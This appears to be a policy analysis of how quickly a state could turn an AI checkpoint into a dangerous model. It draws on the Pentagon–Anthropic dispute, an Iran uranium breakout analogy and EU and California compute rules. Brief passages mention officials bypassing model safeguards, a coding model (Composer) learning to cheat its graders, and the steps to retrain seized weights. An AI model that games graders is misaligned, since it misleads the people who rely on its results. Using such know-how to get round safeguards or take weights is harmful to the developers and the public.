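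Developers routinely extend the length of text a model can handle, as Ai2 and DeepSeek did. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports that a formula fitted to short training runs correctly predicted the improvement from training on up to about 100 billion tokens of long text, more than eight times the length of those runs. The model tested had under a billion parameters. A new owner can also replace some of a model's internal parts, as DeepSeek did with the attention mechanism for V3.2.

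The tokenizer is harder to change because the model has learned a separate list of numbers for every token. Adding tokens can take little training. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) added over 80,000 tokens for Ukrainian to Google's Gemma 3 12B. After a few chip-hours of training, the model scored 77.27 on one group of tests, compared with 78.18 originally, and 11.81 on tests where it had to write text, compared with 12.68. Replacing the whole tokenizer takes extensive continued pretraining, according to earlier findings cited in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025). *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) offers a way to extend a tokenizer but not to swap in someone else's, and it does not establish how little training would be enough. A state could usually accept the old tokenizer, though output would be slower and more expensive in languages it covers badly.

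### Forecasting the gains from RL

The new owner will probably spend much of its compute on RL, so it would help to know in advance how far RL can take a given checkpoint. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes an S-shaped curve for the share of tasks a model solves after RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 chip-hours and B = 1. It scores 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 55% after 70,000. The researchers report that curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched its final score. They also warn that a method that does better in small runs can do worse in large ones.

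*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the measured runs almost perfectly, because the ceiling appears only at levels of compute that most developers can't afford. Forecasts for up to twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. A state could therefore plan a doubling of its RL with some confidence. But Cursor increased its RL more than twentyfold between versions of Composer, and over that range the two formulas can give very different forecasts. This would also make it hard for inspectors to estimate the maximum capability a checkpoint could reach.

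A fixed checkpoint may also become less suitable as RL budgets grow. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for RL follows a power law in training compute. If the best size rises with compute, as it does in pretraining, a state with a very large RL budget would want a bigger model than the one it already has.

### When a fresh start becomes the better use of compute

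If the model stays the same size and its original training tokens help as much as they would in a fresh run on all the data, as they nearly did for Ibrahim and colleagues, continued training saves 1 / (1 + r) of the fresh run's compute. Here r is the number of added tokens divided by the number of original tokens.

A fresh start has the advantage that it can use a better design. Let g be the efficiency gain that is available only to a new model and cannot be added to the old one. At g = 2, for example, a new model needs half as much compute for the same result. Measured in units of the original training, continuing costs r and starting again costs (1 + r) / g. A fresh start is therefore cheaper when

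r > 1 / (g − 1)

| Gain available only to a new model (g) | Fresh start is cheaper when r exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.125 |

Epoch AI's estimate of threefold progress a year would give g = 3 for a year-old checkpoint if none of that progress could be transferred to it. A fresh start would then win once the new owner planned to add half as many tokens as the original run used. However, better data and some design changes can be transferred. If they were worth a factor of two, g would be 1.5, and the break-even ratio of added to original tokens would rise from 0.5 to 2. Cursor's successor to Composer, at very roughly 67 times Kimi's pretraining compute, was so far above both ratios that either value of g would favor a fresh start.

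At the frontier, these ratios are little more than educated guesses. The largest comparison here between continued training at unchanged size and a full fresh start used 10-billion-parameter models, and its fresh model took about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1% of V3's pretraining. It also stopped before RL, so it does not show whether two base models with equal loss would still be equal after RL. The uncertainty is greater for a state that wants to double the size of its model. Liew and Kato's formula gives a threshold for V3 of about 4 trillion tokens counting all its parameters, or about 23 trillion counting only the active ones. They also fitted the formula to dense models, whereas V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

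The case for continuing is strongest when the addition is small relative to the original run. With r at 0.1, a fresh start would have to be 11 times as efficient to beat continued training. Reaching that would take over two years if efficiency tripled annually, even if none of the progress could be transferred to the old model. Once the addition is as large as the original run, the better choice depends on g, which nobody has measured at this scale.

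## The Pentagon and Anthropic: whether a state can take over a company's model

The savings from continued training go only to a state that can get a model's weights and train it further. In 2026 the US Defense Department spent months in a dispute with Anthropic over the terms for military use of its Claude models. The department threatened to use emergency powers, then blacklisted Anthropic, and ended up with less access to Claude than it had at the start. It does not seem to have asked for the weights, which would have been a much larger demand, so the dispute is only an indirect test of whether a state could take them.

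### What the Pentagon demanded

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon accepted terms that ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that the government threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act.

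The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that it lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, which the government does routinely. The president can also make companies accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president sets. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

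Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers two demands the government might have made. The first was that Anthropic supply the same Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, while Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government. The second demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government order one. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

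A demand for the weights would probably fall between the two. Anthropic would not have to build anything, because the weights already exist. But it sells access to its models, not the weights, and the regulations generally let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply. The Commerce Department can override that rule.

How quickly a court acts might matter more than its final ruling. Because refusing a formal order can bring criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do so within days. But if the order were for the model's weights, the government might have a copy before a judge acted, and nobody could be sure later that it had deleted every copy.

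The government never tested this. Lawfare reports that it had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act by the Friday deadline. Hegseth instead announced the supply-chain designation, with a six-month transition. The government probably still has the option of using the Act. Rozenshtein gives September 2026 as the Act's expiry date, but EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that President Trump used it on 22 October, so at least part of it is evidently still in force.

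### The designation in court

The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work. That was a bigger threat to Anthropic than losing the contract, since Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put the company's value at $380 billion. The Pentagon relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

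In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called one designation "illegal and baseless" and found it to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain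 risk*). Lin's ruling was still in effect at that point.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

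According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief said in September that the department had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The government had also tried to depend less on suppliers' goodwill. A presidential memo in June barred them from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops rely on unless the government approved. A government that held the weights would not need such a rule, so it has reason to want them even if it isn't planning a breakout.

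The government found it much easier to block a model than to obtain one on its own terms. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards (*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the reasoning but took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Developers in India lost access overnight, according to Constantin.

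### Use, weights and further training

The Pentagon dispute was about the use of a model that an AI company serves, which is the least of three things a state might obtain from such a company. The user sends text and gets answers back, while the company can change the model, monitor its use or withdraw it. A state with this access could train a weaker model of its own on the answers, a method called distillation, but it could not continue training the original.

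A state that had the weights could run the model on its own chips for as long as it liked, without the company's monitoring. It could also measure the model's loss and try simple fine-tuning. The file is easy to move; Ai2's 166.7-billion-parameter model, for example, takes up 621 GiB, which fits on a portable drive.

To continue training at scale, the state would need everything in the table below. Nobody has published an attempt to continue training a seized model, so the times are rough guesses for a competent team that has only the weights and the software to run the model.

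| Needed besides the weights | What it would take to rebuild |
|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Hours to days, by restarting with small steps. |
| Training code | Weeks to months. The software for running the model reveals its structure, but engineers must still write the code that computes corrections and splits the work over thousands of chips. |
| Chip-specific software | Little work if the state has the same kind of chips, perhaps months if it does not. |
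| Pretraining data | Weeks for a substitute made from public text, and much longer to match a company's own carefully selected collection. |
| RL tasks and graders | Months or more. Each task needs a setting for the model to work in and a reliable way to score the result. |

The optimizer state is the least of these problems, since Cursor evidently managed without Moonshot's. Chip software could be a bigger obstacle with Anthropic's models than with DeepSeek's, because Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. A state with only Nvidia chips might have to rewrite code that Anthropic's engineers had tuned for the others. Errors in the rewritten code can be hard to find, because a training run with a small mistake may finish normally and produce a slightly worse model.

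The missing data would matter less if the state went straight to RL. But RL needs tasks and graders, which are probably the hardest item to replace. DeepSeek needed tens of thousands of problems for R1 alone. Public collections exist, but a frontier model may already solve most of their problems every time, so a better checkpoint needs harder new tasks. The graders also have to be designed carefully, or the model will learn to cheat, as Composer did.

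A captured frontier model could speed up this work by writing training code and, as Cursor's agents did, inventing tasks. But the new owners could not easily learn from the model which of the company's past experiments had failed, or why its engineers had chosen particular settings. That knowledge is split between internal documents and the staff.

If the state took over the whole company, it would get all five items at once and would mainly need the staff to stay. But employees can resign or work slowly, and the government's own rules could drive some of them away. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. If the government applied a similar rule to a model it had taken over, it would lose every foreign researcher on the project just when it needed people who knew the system.

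### Published weights and willing companies

A state can easily get a model's weights when the company publishes them, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese developers do. China's government can download the files, but so can every other government. Published weights therefore give a state no advantage over rivals with similar chips and engineers. These releases usually leave out the optimizer state, the full training data and the RL tasks, though Cursor built on Kimi without them.

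Openly available models also tend to be weaker than the best closed ones. On Epoch AI's public index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower in December 2025 than OpenAI's o3 had in April. A rival trying to estimate breakout time can easily study published weights by running the model many times on dangerous tasks and trying some RL on it to see how fast it improves. But the rival learns nothing this way about models the same developer has not published.

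A state would save the most time if the company cooperated. The company could supply its code, data, RL tasks, staff and unreleased checkpoints, and could train the model in its own data centres. The weights would never have to leave those data centres, and to an outsider the work might look like the company training its next model. The state's preparation time would then be close to the company's own.

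A state with several leading companies needs only one of them to agree, so Anthropic's refusal should not be given too much weight. Rozenshtein notes that by February 2026 other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is also close in capability to Anthropic's Fable 5.2. It scores 176.4 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable, a difference of about two months' progress at Epoch AI's rate of 16.6 points a year. The real gap may be smaller because, as 机器之心 points out, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. However, a company that lets the military use its model for any lawful purpose has not agreed to hand over the weights, and may resist that just as strongly.

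### Checkpoints that outsiders have not seen

However a state gains access, the best starting point may be a model the company has never released. A company can train a model months before selling it, and may keep its strongest models for its own research. It also keeps base models from before RL and checkpoints from before the learning rate fell, which can be easier to train further than the finished product.

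The figures Kaplan published in December 2026 include three unreleased Anthropic models. The table compares their scores, as listed by 机器之心, with the 179.4 scored by Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

| Internal model (2026) | Score | Difference from Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | −3.6 |
| September | 181.8 | +2.4 |
| November | 186.3 | +6.9 |

The November model's lead equals about five months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. Kaplan confirms that it is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. The September model was already better than Fable 5.2, but outsiders learned its score only in December.

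OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. Pachocki included it in the company's loss curve, where it has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, this is a lead of just over two months. Loss doesn't measure what RL has added, so the lead in capability could be larger or smaller.

If the companies kept future frontier models for internal use only, the best checkpoint available to a state would keep improving, while outsiders could infer less and less about it from the public models. However, 机器之心 reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put more work into alignment and protecting its weights. Better protection would make it harder for a foreign state to steal the weights, but it would not stop a government with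 legal power over the company from taking them.

Suppose that a rival considers a score of 200 on Anthropic's index dangerous, and that the state could keep up the commercial pace of 16.6 points a year. The state would need about 15 months to reach that score from Fable 5.2, but about 10 from the November internal model. A rival that looked only at released models would therefore overestimate its warning time by half. The threshold is arbitrary, but the error would be five months for any threshold above 186.3, and a lower threshold would make it a larger share of the total time.

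The rival would also have trouble finding out how large the error was. The two companies published these figures voluntarily, and Pachocki acknowledges that this helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz urged Google and every other frontier developer to publish theirs too. Even an evaluator with access to a company's internal evidence may not be able to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

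Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to 机器之心. The evaluators could then learn what the companies have, but a foreign government would learn only what the companies or their own government agreed to share. The companies' home government can demand more. The Biden administration used its information-gathering powers under the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their training runs and model weights, until a later administration withdrew the order. The home government, which is best placed to use an unreleased checkpoint, may therefore know about it long before rival states do.

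## Iran's enriched uranium: how a part-finished stock shortens breakout

Arms-control negotiators had to account for part-finished stocks long before anyone applied the idea of breakout to AI. A country that has already enriched uranium most of the way to weapons grade can finish quickly with few centrifuges, so anyone who counts only centrifuges will greatly overestimate how much warning they will get. Someone who counts a state's chips but ignores its model checkpoints could make a similar mistake, although breakout time can be calculated much more exactly for uranium.

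### The one-year aim of the 2015 deal

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to less than 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Iran enriches uranium with centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only a little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands together.

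For Iran, breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that this time depends on the country's enrichment capacity and on the amount and enrichment level of its starting uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers therefore restricted Iran's centrifuges and capped its enriched uranium stock at 300 kg of 3.67%-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* adds that the deal also limited the manufacture and testing of advanced centrifuges.

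Together, these limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb's worth of material for at least ten years. Negotiators aimed for that one-year margin, but the agreement does not explicitly require it, according to an earlier edition of the congressional report, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2023). President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

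The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought it more likely to use secret ones. The figure also covered only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb. When the deal was signed, American intelligence agencies thought the other steps towards a bomb, which Iran could carry out while enriching, would take about a year. In 2022 a US official still gave about a year for those steps, so Iran remained much further from a bomb than from having the material for one. Similarly, a state with a good checkpoint might need only weeks of computing but months to prepare the RL tasks.

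### The separative-work calculation

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. The theory goes back to a paper that the physicist Paul Dirac seems to have written in 1941. According to *Another Dirac* (Bernstein, 2010), Dirac never published it, but Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, then a Soviet spy, built the standard account on it.

Suppose a plant splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of waste, which engineers call tails. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each, and the plant loses no uranium, then

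F = P × (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails)

T = F − P

The separative work is

W = P × V(x_product) + T × V(x_tails) − F × V(x_feed)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in.

To make 1 kg at 90% from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails at 0.3%, a plant needs 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails:

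W = 1 × 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.7713 − 218.25 × 4.8689 ≈ 193 units

If the feed is already at 60% and the tails are at 20%, the plant needs only 1.75 kg of feed and leaves 0.75 kg of tails:

W = 1 × 1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081 ≈ 2.2 units

Tails of 20% would be wasteful in a commercial plant, but a country in a hurry can use more feed to reduce the work needed. Making that 1.75 kg of feed had already taken about 219 units of work, or 99% of the total. Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* gives 97% because it assumes a 93% product and tails of 0.3%.

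The next table keeps the tails at 0.3% throughout, so that the starting points are comparable.

| Starting material | Uranium-238 per kg of uranium-235 | Feed for 1 kg at 90% | Work left | Share already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 140 kg | 218 kg | 193 units | 0% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 19 kg | 56 units | 71% |
| 20% | 4 kg | 4.6 kg | 18 units | 90% |
| 60% | 0.7 kg | 1.5 kg | 4.5 units | 98% |

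Most of the work of enriching uranium goes into removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 is gone by the time the mixture reaches 5% uranium-235. Making reactor fuel therefore takes more than two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

### What a count of centrifuges misses

Holdren estimates that an implosion bomb, the more efficient of the two basic designs, needs about 25 kg of material. If a country's centrifuges can do 5,000 units of enrichment work a year, the time it needs to produce 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% depends on the uranium it already has.

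| Starting material | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 4,820 units | 50 weeks |
| The most the 2015 deal allowed, then natural uranium | 3,880 units | 40 weeks |
| 44 kg at 60% | 56 units | 4 days |

The deal's cap, shown in the middle row, allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough for less than a third of the bomb.

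Holdren's figures for Iran show how large the error can be. If only 1% of the centrifuges Iran had in early 2025 survived or could be replaced, they could do at least 1,000 units of enrichment work a year. Starting from natural uranium, they would take about five years to make the material for one bomb. If Iran could also recover a quarter of its uranium enriched to 60%, the same machines could make enough for three bombs in four and a half months.

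Holdren estimates that all of Iran's centrifuges together could do 60,000 to 100,000 separative work units a year. At that rate, Iran could in theory have turned 60% uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a day. The intelligence estimate of up to a week presumably allowed for moving the material and rearranging the centrifuges, which take up most of the time when so little separative work is left.

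### Iran's stock, and what inspectors know about it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20% and about six tonnes enriched to up to 5%. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* states that, by an IAEA yardstick, the 60% material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The calculation above also gives ten, at 44 kg per bomb.

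The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived. But inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and in June 2026 the IAEA said it could not give the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

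The IAEA's latest report, from 13 November, does not resolve this. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Inspectors have never seen it, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran blamed the lack of inspections on the attacks and the threat of more, and argued that its enemies could use information from inspections to choose targets (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

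Iran's case is a warning against relying on sabotage to stop a dangerous AI project, as the MAIM proposal does. The bombing wrecked most of the known enrichment machinery, but it probably spared much of the uranium, which had already been through nearly all of the enrichment needed for a weapon. Outsiders can no longer track that uranium. An attack on data centres could likewise destroy a state's chips while copies of its best models survived elsewhere. The state would then also have a reason to keep inspectors out.

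### How far checkpoints resemble enriched uranium

A model checkpoint resembles a stock of uranium enriched to 60% because someone has already done much of the work. For example, training V3's base model took 95% of the chip time that went into DeepSeek's R1. Anyone can calculate in advance how much of the enrichment work is done, because the target is fixed, but a checkpoint's share of the total work shrinks as its new owner adds training, as Kimi's did between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5.

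Iran would use up about 44 kg of its 60% uranium on each bomb, so other countries could limit the number of bombs by limiting the stock. The owner of a checkpoint, by contrast, can copy it and reuse it any number of times. DeepSeek started from the V3 base model three times on the way to R1, and a state could try several methods at once without changing the original. The runs would still compete for chips, which would limit how much training the state could do.

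The enrichment level needed for a uranium bomb is fairly well defined. There is some leeway, since Holdren calculates that Iran's 440 kg could make four or five bombs without further enrichment, though they would be too heavy for a missile. But physicists can work out what is possible at each level, and raising the target from 90% to 93% adds less than 4% to the work of enriching from natural uranium. Nobody knows what score, loss or amount of compute makes an AI model dangerous. At Epoch AI's rate of 16.6 points a year on the capability index, moving the danger threshold by ten points shifts the date a model reaches it by about seven months.

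The starting point is also harder to measure for a model than for uranium. Inspectors with access can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, and by June 2025 they had verified 98% of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. With a model, they would have to estimate what it could do after further training, and even its current capability is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the capability of OpenAI's o3 was five points wide, equal to three to four months of frontier progress.

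### A proposal to pause AI by breakout time

In September 2026 a post on LessWrong, an online forum for debating AI risk, proposed an AI pause modelled on the Iran deal. The author wrote it quickly, ahead of a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and admits that some parts are underspecified. The pause would cap models well below the danger level, so that even a skilled and well-funded team starting from the best permitted model would need a long time to reach that level. The two capabilities the author counts as dangerous are fully automated self-improvement and the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

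The author thinks human institutions need about a year to react, and wants a breakout time of at least two to three years because the estimates are so uncertain that what looks like three years might really be one. By the same reasoning, what looks like two years might really be eight months, so the lower end of the target range would not guarantee a year to react.

Negotiators could lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips or weaker models. In the author's example, permitting GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The overseers could also tighten the limits later, for example by ordering the destruction of the strongest permitted model if somebody leaked a more efficient training method.

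The Iran deal involved a similar trade, but the separative-work formula gives the number of centrifuges equivalent to a given stock of enriched uranium. In the example above, a country with no enriched stock could have 24% more centrifuges than one with the deal's maximum stock and still need 40 weeks. No such formula exists for chips and models. Doubling the chips halves the time only if computing is the sole bottleneck. If returns diminish as in Gan's model of a pause, where quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, doubling the chips would cut the time by just 29%. Negotiators who assumed the wrong relationship could allow far too many chips or give up useful models for little benefit.

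### Is enrichment linear and AI progress not?

The author thinks AI needs a wider margin than uranium because AI progress speeds up. The author argues that every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to make, and having half of what a bomb needs does not make the other half easier to produce. An AI model, by contrast, helps researchers build the next one, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities should go faster than the fifth before it.

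This is true of the quantity of uranium but not of its enrichment. A second kilogram at 90% takes as much work as the first, but each stage of enrichment takes less time than the one before. If a country with 5,000 units of capacity enriches one bomb's worth in stages, going from natural uranium to 5% takes about 36 weeks, from 5% to 20% ten weeks, from 20% to 60% less than four weeks, and from 60% to 90% just over one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says it is concerned about the 20% line because a country that has reached that level has done about 90% of the work.

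Breakout time is the work left divided by the speed of working. Enriching uranium reduces the work left but does not make the centrifuges run faster, while a better AI model may reduce the work left and also raise the speed. An inspector who knows the uranium stock and the centrifuges can calculate exactly how much enrichment shortens breakout. To do the same for AI, the inspector would have to know how much the model speeds up research, which is uncertain because new ideas may also become harder to find.

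The effect on a pause could be large. Suppose the danger line is 20 points above the best permitted model and research initially gains 10 points a year. At constant speed, a breakout takes two years, and permitting models ten points stronger would halve that. If the speed instead doubles smoothly with every ten points gained, the first ten points take about nine months and the next ten just over four. Permitting the stronger models would then cut the warning time by two thirds, from 13 months to about four. The author's case for an early limit therefore still holds despite the mistake about uranium, provided better models do speed up research this much.

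### Objections to deleting weights

The author believes that at the current pace, AI companies are one to two years from fully automated self-improvement, and that this is less time than the target. The author therefore suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would set back every developer that relies on those models, including those that train their own models on the answers.

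There is a real argument for deleting models, because a government that does so in good faith will not have them five years later if it changes its mind or a new government takes over. Stein-Perlman's worry about improvements in post-training methods would also matter less if the strongest checkpoints no longer existed.

But the deletion could not remove models that anyone can already download. The author estimates that the best of these are six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Adding that lag to the author's estimate of one to two years gives 18 to 32 months at the current commercial pace, so deleting every closed model might still fall short of even the two-year target. A state working alone and in secret would probably be slower than the whole industry, but the author's plan would still need strict limits on chips.

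Verification is a bigger problem. If Iran handed over its uranium, inspectors could weigh what arrived and compare it with their records. But inspectors could watch a company erase a model without knowing whether somebody had kept a copy on a portable drive. Deletion would also make a hidden copy more valuable, because rivals would have given up theirs, so the states most willing to cheat would gain the most.

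Governments may refuse anyway. Iran has rejected any deal that sends its enriched uranium abroad, and its security chief said in November that it would not remove "a single atom" (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026)). Leading AI models are also used commercially every day, and researchers need strong models to study how such systems fail. Storing the weights under joint guard would leave these uses possible, but it would create an obvious target for theft or seizure and would do nothing about hidden copies.

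US officials came to think that a return to the 2015 limits would no longer give a full year's warning, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. AI developers would likewise keep their methods, data and training code even if they deleted every model. How quickly they could rebuild a model would depend on their chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take under two weeks on 100,000 B300 chips, but 3.7 years on 1,000.

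## Laws and treaty drafts that count training compute

No existing law limits breakout time directly. Laws aimed at the most powerful AI models identify them mainly by training compute, so it matters whether they count the compute already used to train a checkpoint that a developer takes over. The European Union and California both count at least some of it. A treaty draft from MIRI instead sets a separate, much lower limit on any training added to an existing model.

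### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The Act does not cap training compute. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

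The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that if a company continues training its own model, everything from the start of the large pretraining run onwards is one model, and the compute adds up. DeepSeek's V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 would therefore count as a single model, with a total of roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

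If a different company continues the training, it becomes responsible for the modified model only if it adds more than a third of the compute used for the original, which for V3 would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of a legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and otherwise 10^23, the level at which the European Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications above the one-third limit as exceptional.

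Once a company has passed that test, its model's total compute helps determine whether the systemic-risk duties apply. The total includes the compute behind any weights the company started from and the compute used to generate private training data, even data the company later discarded. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments, the training of separate reward models, and the training of a "parent" model whose answers the company used for distillation. If the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too, whatever the total.

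The threshold dates from 2023 and covers more models as training runs grow. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), this package postpones the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the Act.

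The rules for general-purpose models apply once a company puts a model on the EU market, and they exempt models still in research and development. The rules cover internal use only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A government that secretly continued training a commercial model would probably fall outside these rules.

### California's threshold

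California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", so a company cannot stay below the threshold by relabeling the last part of its training.

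However, the duties fall on "frontier developers", which must themselves have used, or intend to use, that much computing power on the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The result, at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, appears to be a frontier model with no frontier developer, because neither company used 10^26 FLOP by itself. A court might disagree, since the definition of a developer refers back to the rule that counts compute from the original training run.

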